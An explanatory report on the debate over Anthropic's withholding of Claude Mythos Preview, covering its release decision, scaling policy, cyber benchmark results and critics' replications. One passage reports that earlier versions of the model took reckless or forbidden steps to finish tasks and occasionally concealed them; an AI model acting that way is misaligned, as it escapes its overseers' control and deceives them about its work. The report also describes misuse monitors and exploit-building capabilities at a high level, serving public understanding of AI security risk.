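# The debate over Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

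## What did Anthropic withhold, and what reasons did it give?

On 7 April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, and said it would not offer the model to the public, mainly because of its skill at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. About 50 organisations received access through a defensive programme, Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview started an argument that ran through April and May 2026. Some critics doubted that the danger was as great as Anthropic said. Sam Altman, the head of rival OpenAI, spoke of "fear-based marketing", and others recalled that OpenAI had held back a much weaker model, GPT-2, in 2019. Some people thought the choice of who received the model was elitist, while some public officials praised Anthropic's restraint.

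### Flaws, exploits and patches

The dispute involves a few terms from computer security, which the example of a faulty lock can explain. Suppose a manufacturer has sold the same front-door lock to a million households, and the lock springs open when someone presses one particular spot. The weak spot is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. It is a zero-day as long as the manufacturer doesn't know about it, because the manufacturer has had no days to fix it.

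As the research group Epoch AI pointed out in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an attacker needs both a vulnerability and an exploit, which is working code or input that turns the vulnerability into an attack. The software's developer can release a patch to fix the vulnerability, but the patch protects only the users who install it, so the flaw can remain useful to attackers long after the patch is released.

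A locksmith who could find the weak spots in any lock overnight would have a dual-use skill, because it could help manufacturers improve their locks and burglars break in. Safeguards are whatever makes the locksmith turn burglars away. In an AI model, they consist of training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and external filters that block such requests. But a manufacturer and a burglar may ask for exactly the same thing.

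### The leak and the announcement

The public learned about the model twelve days early because Anthropic had left a draft blog post about it in an unsecured data store. Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) described the draft on 26 March in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) traced the leak to the software behind Anthropic's website, which made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it as private. This exposed close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed the store after Fortune contacted it.

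In the draft, Anthropic described the model as the most powerful it had ever developed, in a new tier above Opus, until then its largest and most expensive line. Two versions of the text later surfaced online, identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other Capybara, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the model was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders could respond. It therefore planned to give access first to organisations that could use it as a "head start" in securing their own code. It also said the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. When Nolan asked, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers and called it "a step change".

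The leaked draft shows that Anthropic had written down both the security rationale and the plan to start with defenders before any critic questioned them, which makes it hard to argue that the company invented them afterwards. The draft also mentions the cost of running the model, a point that sceptics later raised. But it was copy for a product launch, with headings and a publication date, so it cannot settle how much each consideration mattered inside the company.

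Anthropic's formal announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April and introduced Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model. In a technical post the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had not explicitly trained the model for hacking skills, which had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work unsupervised. If hacking skill comes with coding skill, a developer cannot easily leave it out, and any competitor that trains a model to code better is likely to get one that hacks better too.

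Eleven companies and foundations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined Anthropic as launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. After the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) they send to the model and $125 per million it produces. Anthropic separately gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

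Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests, risks and release decision, allows partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic watches that use with automated monitors, which sort suspicious activity into three groups: work that is almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; work that is sometimes innocent but potentially very harmful, such as building exploits; and work that is usually innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not block partners' flagged requests, because defenders need to do much of the same work as attackers. It intended to block everything in the first group and most exploit-building on a model for general sale.

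### The stated reasons

In the introduction to the system card, Anthropic described the model's cybersecurity skills and said the decision against general availability was "largely due to these capabilities". That wording allows for other reasons, but the company named none there. In the abstract, it attributed the decision more broadly to the model's "large increase in capabilities".

Within cybersecurity, Anthropic seems to have worried more about the model's ability to build exploits than its ability to find flaws. It was already selling Claude Opus 4.6, which Carlini and colleagues rated as very good at finding vulnerabilities but much less effective at exploiting them. On 22 May, several of the same researchers wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that Mythos Preview's exploit-building was "one of our primary motivations" for the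 limited rollout. They had been most concerned that it could turn single flaws into usable tools and then join those tools into a complete attack.

The system card also contains a footnote that commentators read in opposite ways. Anthropic wrote there that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, is the company's own set of rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. The edition in force on 7 April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), lists four capabilities that call for stronger precautions:

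- helping people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons
- helping expert teams to develop new weapons of that kind
- having the access and the ability to carry out serious sabotage, for instance inside an AI company
- automating or greatly speeding up research, above all research on AI itself

Hacking is not on the list, so a model could become far better at breaking into computers without reaching any of the thresholds. This is roughly what happened. In the system card explaining why it was withholding the model, Anthropic also concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low".

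The two statements are compatible, but only under a narrow meaning of "catastrophic". In the RSP the word refers to existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and a wave of cyberattacks could do great damage without amounting to either. For legal purposes Anthropic uses a second, much lower threshold, which includes harm on the scale of 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars in damage. In the Glasswing announcement Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year. On that estimate, a rise of half of one per cent would exceed a billion dollars. The finding that risks remained low is therefore little guide to the danger that led to the decision.

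The footnote shows that Anthropic's policy allowed the decision but did not require it. In an appendix, Anthropic reserved the right to take "cautionary action, such as refraining from training or deploying models" in situations that its commitments do not cover. Anthropic (2026) explained in the policy's change log that it had clarified this right on 2 April, five days before the announcement, after readers had found the earlier wording unclear. No rule set the conditions for ending the restriction, so Anthropic could lift it whenever it judged the time right.

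Opinions differed on whether this was reassuring. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* disputed the view that the policy had simply failed to stop a dangerous release, and suggested Anthropic meant that the model posed a specific threat that justified a limited release, not that it was a general intelligence grown too powerful. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it alarming that the RSP had missed the risk, but somewhat comforting that Anthropic had held the model back anyway. On this view, everything depends on trusting the company to act well without a rule, since a company with poor judgement will find a way around one.

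Mowshowitz also remarked that Anthropic knew about the model when it rewrote the policy. The dates support this, since Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic opened an early version of the model to its own staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has no entry for hacking in its table of thresholds.

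The system card does not support the common belief that Anthropic withheld the model because it had misbehaved in testing. During testing and early internal use, earlier versions occasionally took reckless or forbidden steps to finish a task, and in rare cases concealed what they had done. Anthropic judged the resulting risk "ultimately manageable" and described the final version as the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one whose behaviour came closest to what its developers intended. It added that the model probably also carried the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because greater ability makes a rare lapse more harmful. Even so, Anthropic kept using the model widely in-house and gave it to outside partners for work on important software, which suggests that the model's conduct was not the decisive worry.

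Anthropic wrote in the Glasswing announcement that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear there and came mostly from journalists and commentators. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026), published a day after the announcement, attributed similar wording to the company. The Decoder asked whether Mythos was "really too dangerous to release", and *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, presented the phrase as Anthropic's own conclusion.

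Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations and intended to sell comparable models once it had better safeguards. The popular version is therefore misleading, because it suggests that nobody received the model and that Anthropic had made a lasting judgment about a kind of technology. It has some basis, since Anthropic's announcement described capabilities that make AI models "dangerous in the wrong hands".

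### The argument in five premises

Anthropic spread its case over several documents and never set it out in steps. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Claude Mythos Preview finds and exploits software flaws at a level that only the most skilled humans surpass.
2. If Anthropic sold it to everyone at once, attackers would profit before defenders could patch the flaws it finds.
3. Safeguards that would reliably stop attackers from using it are not ready.
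4. Giving it first to organisations that maintain critical software allows patches to come before attacks.
5. Other developers will soon have similar models, whatever Anthropic does.

Anthropic therefore concluded that it should restrict access for now and that defenders should use that time to fix as much as they could.

As evidence of Claude Mythos Preview's skill, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also found an improvement over earlier models. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. If that is typical, selling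 the model openly would create new hackers as well as speed up existing ones.

The claim that attackers would benefit first is more contestable, because selling the model openly would also have helped many defenders who never received access. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that earlier tools for automatically testing software had raised the same fear and then become a mainstay of defence. They expected powerful language models to favour defenders in the long run too, but worried that attackers could have the advantage during the transition "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models".

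The strongest support for that concern is that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched. Flaws could now be found quickly, but repairing them still depended on people. Anthropic's contractors checked the serious reports by hand before passing them on, partly to avoid swamping the volunteers and companies who maintain the software. Those maintainers then had to write a fix and persuade users to install it, and an attacker needs only one flaw that is still open. This is a good reason for a delay, but it does not show that open sale would have done more harm than good over a longer period, which Anthropic did not estimate.

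Anthropic's position on safeguards rests on the dual-use problem. The model had become better at refusing. In the company's adversarial tests, attempts at misuse succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6, and hacking was among the areas that improved. Anthropic evidently did not regard this as sufficient. One possible reason, given by thezvi, is that many requests look identical whatever the intention behind them, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers would also stop defenders. Selecting customers avoids this problem for a while, because Anthropic can judge an organisation more easily than it can judge a single request, but this works only with a small number of customers.

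Whether restricted access brings patches before attacks depends on how much important software the chosen organisations maintain. Anthropic said their systems represent "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface", meaning the places where an attacker could get in. Software outside the programme benefits only indirectly, through reports from Anthropic and its partners or components it shares with their software, and computers whose owners don't install updates do not benefit at all.

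Anthropic's prediction that similar models would soon exist elsewhere carries much of the weight, and it works both for and against the decision. It makes the head start urgent. If nobody else could build such a model for ten years, Anthropic could lock this one away, and there would be little reason to rush it to 50 organisations. The same prediction also makes the head start short, because withholding one model does nothing to slow down the others. For any given flaw, the policy succeeds only if

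time to find, check, patch and install < time until attackers have a comparable model.

Anthropic intended to publish the details of a flaw no later than 135 days after reporting it to the developer, so a flaw reported on 7 April would become public by 20 August. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available within six to twelve months, which means late November 2026 at the earliest. If they arrive that early, defenders had only until about 10 July, some three months after 7 April, to report flaws and still be sure of the full 135 days for repairs. Many patches take much less time than that. But the calculation leaves out the time users need to install them, and determined attackers may get hold of a comparable model before it is widely available.

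The decision makes most sense if competitors were several months behind. If they had already caught up by April, the restriction would have done almost nothing for defenders, which is why critics worked so hard to show what other models could do.

### What Anthropic promised

In its announcement, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, which is a statement of intent rather than a pledge. It said it would test and refine new safeguards on an upcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk. Its "eventual goal" was to let customers use models of the same class safely and at scale, for security and other work. Anthropic moved towards this goal in June with Claude Fable 5, a model for general use with added safeguards, and kept the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners.

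Anthropic's fourth undertaking, the only one with a deadline, was to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July 2026, on what it had learned and on the repairs it could disclose. It also announced a Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals could apply for relief if the new safeguards interfered with legitimate work. It suggested that, in the medium term, an independent body with members from companies and governments might be a better home for large security projects of this kind, but it gave no date for a handover.

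## What could the model do, and who checked?

Most of the evidence published in April 2026 came from Anthropic's staff. The British government's AI Security Institute ran separate tests, and results on two academic benchmarks followed in May. The tests measured how well models could find vulnerabilities and build exploits for them. Claude Mythos Preview beat Claude Opus 4.6 at both, with a much larger lead in building exploits.

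### Finding flaws

CyberGym is a public test of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The model gets a general description of each flaw and must find and reproduce it. With one attempt per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83.1% and Opus 4.6 on 66.6%. The writer Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, called the gap "solid incremental progress". That is a fair description of this result, although failures fell by half, from about 500 to about 250.

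Carlini and colleagues acknowledged another weakness of tests built on known flaws, which is that a model may have read about the flaws during training. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known flaws in Linux, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. They therefore turned to zero-days, which the model cannot have memorised.

Their best-known example is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that often runs firewalls and routers and has a reputation for security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash an OpenBSD machine remotely. Anthropic found it in a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

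The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses to process video. Human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed it. Anthropic did not rate the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Both cases are good evidence that the model can find flaws others have overlooked. They are weaker evidence of danger, since the worst flaw Anthropic found in OpenBSD lets an attacker crash a computer but not take it over. Tests of the model's ability to build exploits give stronger grounds for alarm.

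### Building exploits

The most widely repeated figure came from a test on the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 had earlier found a set of flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla, its maker, fixed in version 148. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the crashes these flaws caused and asked each model to build an exploit that could copy a secret file. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

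According to the system card, Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 groups and gave the model five attempts at each, or 250 in all. If the 181 successes came from those attempts, the success rate was 72%, but Anthropic didn't state the two counts together.

Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two flaws, which Mythos Preview picked out as the most promising wherever it started. Anthropic then repeated the test without those two flaws, and the model still did better than the older models. Overall, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably. Four against one is a more sober comparison than 181 against two, because the larger numbers mainly reflect how reliably the model can repeat a success.

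Anthropic also ran the test on the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages, without the browser's process sandbox and other defences. A sandbox confines that code so that an attacker who takes control of it still cannot reach the rest of the computer. To attack an ordinary Firefox user, someone with one of these exploits would normally need at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox. This was Gary Marcus's first objection in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*.

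Carlini and colleagues reported that the model had also written a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's, but they gave no details that an outsider could check. For exploits like this, they published only a digital fingerprint of the file, so that anyone could later confirm that Anthropic had the file in April. They acknowledged that the fingerprint proves nothing about what the file contains.

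Anthropic also ran a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects. It ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data, and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale from a basic crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never got further, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten separate, fully patched targets.

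Ten out of 7,000 is only one in 700, but the model had a single try at each entry point, and automated tools already test the projects continually.

### The measurements of 22 May

Anthropic designed and graded the Firefox test itself. Six weeks later, Cheng and colleagues published results from three more tests of exploit-building, two of which came from university researchers.

| Test | Task | Claude Mythos Preview | Comparison |
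|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome | Full control of the engine's process in 21 cases | None for any other model in the same set-up |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software, with two hours for each | 157 successes | 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench | Steal simulated money through 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency | All 12, worth $35 million | About $20 million for the next-best model tested |

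ExploitBench addresses the complaint about Firefox most directly, because V8's own sandbox stayed on. The top grade still means control of something like a single browser tab, and an attacker would need more to take over the computer. Anthropic ran the Claude models, and Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, who wrote the test, verified the results and full transcripts it gave them. A program scored the runs, with no human or AI judge.

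Lee also studied some of the attempts closely. In one, the model carried out a plan that Lee had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on the technique. This is a specialist's judgement of a single case, but the model's use of the technique is hard to explain by memory alone.

On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.6 but still failed more than four-fifths of the tasks, even though the standard set-up switched off several protections. If successes that used a flaw other than the intended one are included, the totals rise to 226 for Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.6, a ratio of about six to one. Anthropic ran the trials of both models.

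In both academic tests, the model was given the flaw at the start, so the results measure only its ability to build exploits. In SCONE-bench, the model must also find the flaw, but Anthropic helped create that test and ran it. SCONE-bench also has only 12 flaws, which vary widely in value, so one or two extra successes can change the total by millions of dollars.

### The British government's test

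The AI Security Institute tested the model in two formats. One was the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", to prove that it got in. Each task tests one skill in isolation. On the institute's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

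The other format is a cyber range, a simulated network on which an attacker has to link many steps across several computers. The institute's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

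Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. For three successes in ten, the Wilson 95% interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives a range of about 11% to 60% for the true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. A model with a true rate of 60% would still score three or fewer in about one of every 18 such tests, and a model with a true rate of 11% would score three or more in about one of every 11. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can complete the attack but poor evidence of how often it would.

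The institute (AISI) got these results from a version of the model it received before the announcement. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. By the same formula, that is compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 83%. The two ranges overlap so much that the apparent doubling could be chance.

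The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished it. The AI Security Institute had warned against reading that failure as a sign of weakness with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the part of the range that simulates ordinary office computers.

The institute noted that its testers told the model to attack and gave it network access, so it didn't have to break in from outside. The test ranges lacked active defenders and the usual security tools, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

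That conclusion is narrower than many headlines suggested, but a great many small organisations probably fit the description. The test may also have understated the model's ability, because the institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens and the model was still making progress near that limit.

### How many of the "thousands" were real?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, noted that Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities but gave no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing security tools. In remarks republished by the institute, she added that the lack of even a limited release for independent evaluation "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims".

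A false positive is a report of a flaw that isn't there. A high rate of false positives wastes experts' time. Suppose a model reports 10,000 flaws and an expert needs two hours to check each one. The checking would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people.

- If 5% of the reports are false, the experts confirm 9,500 flaws, at a cost of about two hours each.
- If 90% are false, they confirm 1,000 flaws, at a cost of 20 hours each.

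The developer could announce "thousands of flaws" before the checking began, whether the model had done most of the work of finding them or had only produced a huge number of leads that skilled people would have to sort. If it had only produced leads, it would be much less useful to both defenders and unskilled attackers.

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, raised the same concern. It cited research in which similar models caught nearly every real bug but also reported convincing flaws in correct code.

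In April, Anthropic disclosed that its contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Tom's Hardware objected that the claim of thousands of severe zero-days relied on just those 198 reviews.

Anthropic sent its contractors the most severe findings and didn't explain how it had chosen these 198 reports, which is a bigger problem than the size of the sample. If it had picked 198 reports at random, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 84% and 93%, which is precise enough. Agreement about severity also differs from a false-positive rate.

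Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues described in April were errors in how a program handles its memory. A standard tool can confirm these errors automatically, because a program either misuses its memory or doesn't. For this reason, the researchers had not yet come across a false positive in FFmpeg.

Anthropic published better numbers on 22 May. By then the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic also reported that Cloudflare, one of its partners, considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers', but gave no figure.

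About one report in ten was therefore false, which is much closer to the good case in the invented example than to the bad one. Schneier and Lie had asked for the rate in the model's raw output, which this figure does not measure. In the procedure Anthropic described in April, another copy of the model reviews each report and discards those that are mistaken or trivial. This matters less to a defender than it may seem, because the discarded reports use computing time but no expert's attention.

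The severity ratings were less reliable. The model overstated the severity of 31% of the flaws that proved real, so exact agreement on this batch was at most 69%. Anthropic chose the two batches at different times and perhaps in different ways, but the drop from 89% suggests that the April figure was too high.

On these numbers, "thousands" of serious flaws was a reasonable estimate. Reviewers had confirmed about 1,100 in open-source software, and Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 by assuming that the unchecked reports were as likely to be correct as the checked ones. If its reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the final number will be lower.

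Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, published a much less impressive result. His post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) describes a report that someone with access to the model produced for the project. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team judged that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real, low-severity vulnerability.

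Five reports are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, and the team found barely any false positives among the roughly twenty ordinary bugs that the model also listed. The case does show that mistakes are likely when no tool can automatically check whether the model is right, as happened here because the scan found no memory errors in curl. The three false positives concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and people who knew the project had to recognise that it wasn't a flaw.

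Stenberg's experience also bears on Khlaaf's other point, the lack of a comparison with existing tools. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was significantly better at finding problems. He acknowledged, though, that the earlier tools had an advantage because there were more bugs, and easier ones, to find when they were used. A fair comparison would give each tool the same code and budget, and Anthropic published no such comparison. The curl scan is also weak evidence about the model's ability to build exploits, which worried Anthropic more.

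### Do attackers need zero-days?

A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, told the Guardian that real intrusions seldom need a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw. An intruder with a stolen password can log in, and many organisations run old software with well-known flaws. If that is how most break-ins happen, a model that finds unknown flaws may not make much difference to them.

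The objection is stronger against Anthropic's presentation of the model, which emphasised decades-old zero-days, than against the model itself, which could also exploit ordinary weaknesses. The system card includes results from unnamed outside testers, who built practice networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords because real organisations often have those problems. An early version of Mythos Preview completed an attack on one such company network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours, but it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

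Whether cheap exploits would change the pattern depends partly on why zero-days are rare. Part of the reason is probably that they are expensive, so attackers save them for valuable targets. If the price fell, criminals could afford to use them on smaller ones. But stealing a password would often still be cheaper, and Anthropic reported that its OpenBSD search cost up to $20,000. A government or a large criminal group could afford a search like that, but most petty criminals could not.

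At the price Glasswing partners pay once their credits run out, attempting the complete attack in "The Last Ones" with all 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discounts, and most attempts failed. This isn't obviously cheaper than paying a skilled person for 20 hours. But an attacker using the model wouldn't need a skilled person and could run many attempts at once.

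Cheap exploits would probably matter most for flaws that are already public. Carlini and colleagues gave the model known flaws in Linux, and it produced working exploits without further human help. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. They estimated that such work would traditionally have taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. Organisations that install updates a week or two late have had some protection because few attackers could build an exploit that quickly. They would lose much of that protection if a model of this kind were on general sale.

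## Could other models already do the same?

Several well-known critics said in April that customers could already buy a model that did roughly the same work as Claude Mythos Preview. If so, withholding it protected very little.

Public models were already good at finding vulnerabilities in early 2026, and the evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at it is mixed. But they were poor at building exploits for difficult targets, and Mythos Preview had a large lead in that skill. Anthropic had made the same distinction between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for Opus 4.6 in March, a month before the launch.

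### The trend before April

Language models had shown some hacking ability for at least two years. Newport recalled a 2024 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities it was given, while the older GPT-3.5 exploited almost none. In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed able, in his experiments, to search for a working exploit without human help. He had not yet tried them on anything as large as a web browser. That gap seems important, because Opus 4.6 almost always failed in Anthropic's later Firefox test.

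People who receive bug reports also noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-generated reports used to be "AI slop", so obviously wrong that they were almost funny, but had since become good. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Willison's post appeared on the day of the announcement, so the change came earlier. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since late February, but they can hardly account for the good reports that Kroah-Hartman said were reaching "all open source projects".

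Eight days before the announcement, Thomas Ptacek, a veteran security researcher, published *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, which predicted that AI agents would soon do most of the work of finding flaws. Ptacek had talked to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, whose team had used Opus 4.6 to find and confirm 500 serious vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 was publicly available, and Ptacek thought anyone could take 15 minutes to write the scripts that the team used to run it.

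Ptacek's main argument was economic. Skilled attackers are scarce, so they concentrate on valuable targets such as browsers and phones and leave routers, printers and hospital systems alone. Attackers can aim a tireless agent at all of them. Another veteran, Jericho (2026), agreed a week later in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*. None of the researchers Ptacek consulted disputed the direction of the forecast, but one expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even after flaws became easy to find.

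### The sceptics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called the announcement overblown. His reasons were that Anthropic had run its Firefox test with the browser's sandbox off, that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could already do "a fair amount" of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," Marcus wrote, but he accepted that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and technical defences.

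Newport went further and suggested that the model might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a handful of benchmarks. Anthropic had said that Opus 4.6 found over 500 zero-days, some decades old, and Newport thought the new announcement mostly replaced "500" with "thousands".

Bruce Schneier's position was more complicated than the headlines suggest. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) called the launch "very much a PR play" and wrote that the security company AISLE had replicated the findings with older, cheaper, public models. In the same post, he acknowledged that the new models wrote effective exploits without human involvement, and said that people who were panicking were right about the problem, if not necessarily about its timing. In a video interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, he said that, on the evidence, the model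 "might not be" a step change.

Two weeks after the first post, Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, called the model "a real but incremental step". They warned that people overlook large changes that happen in small steps. They argued that even if last year's models could have found the same flaws, the models of five years ago could not have. Schneier disputed that Mythos Preview was unique but agreed with Anthropic that the danger was real.

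All three critics relied on the same experiment, by AISLE, for the claim that cheaper models could match Mythos Preview. Newport appears to have counted it twice, once through a post by the head of the AI company Hugging Face and once under the name of the AISLE scientist who ran it. A reader pointed this out in the comments.

### What AISLE's models were shown

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, so it had a commercial interest in the answer. Within two days of the announcement, its founder, Stanislav Fort, published *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which described an experiment on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort isolated the function (a short, named block of code) that contained each flaw and asked small, cheap models to assess it.

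All eight models detected a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. Anthropic had presented this flaw as one of its most serious finds because it lets an attacker take full control of a machine remotely. The cheapest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than half a per cent of the $25 that Glasswing partners pay for the text they send to Mythos Preview. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and although one model explained it fully and another came close, a third classed the code as robust.

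Fort acknowledged the limits of this test. The models received the relevant function at the start, often with a hint, and the OpenBSD prompt named the part of the code's behaviour that they should think about. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview a whole project and asked it to find a vulnerability, whereas most of the searching had already been done for the models in Fort's test.

The experiment also showed how often such models raise false alarms. After a reader tried the repaired FreeBSD function on one of the models, Fort gave both versions to six models, three times each. All 18 answers about the flawed version were correct, but 12 of the 18 answers about the repaired version still reported a vulnerability. Only one model was right all three times about the repaired version, and random guessing would achieve that one time in eight.

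False alarms become a bigger problem when a model has to search a whole project. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions and ten of them are flawed. A model that flags all ten, along with two-thirds of the sound ones, produces about 6,660 false alarms. The rate for ordinary code is probably lower, since ordinary code looks much less like flawed code than a repaired function does. But even at 5%, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real flaw.

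Fort answered that the system around the model, called a harness or scaffold, should handle this problem. The harness chooses which code the model sees, gives it tools and checks its answers. With a good harness, Fort argued, many cheap models searching everywhere could find more bugs than a single brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

Two other security firms, which also sell tools of this kind, tested parts of this argument. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test of five public models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* covers those two flaws and several others. Both firms tested Opus 4.6, and its results depended heavily on how they presented the code.

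| Test | What Opus 4.6 received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | The whole file | Right function in 7 of 8 attempts, but never as the main finding | Missed in all 8 attempts |
| Semgrep | Only the flawed function | Right function and part of the explanation in all 8 | Full explanation in 1 of 8, partial in 7 |
| Vidoc Security | The whole file, which the model first divided into chunks | Found in all 3 attempts | Found in all 3 attempts |

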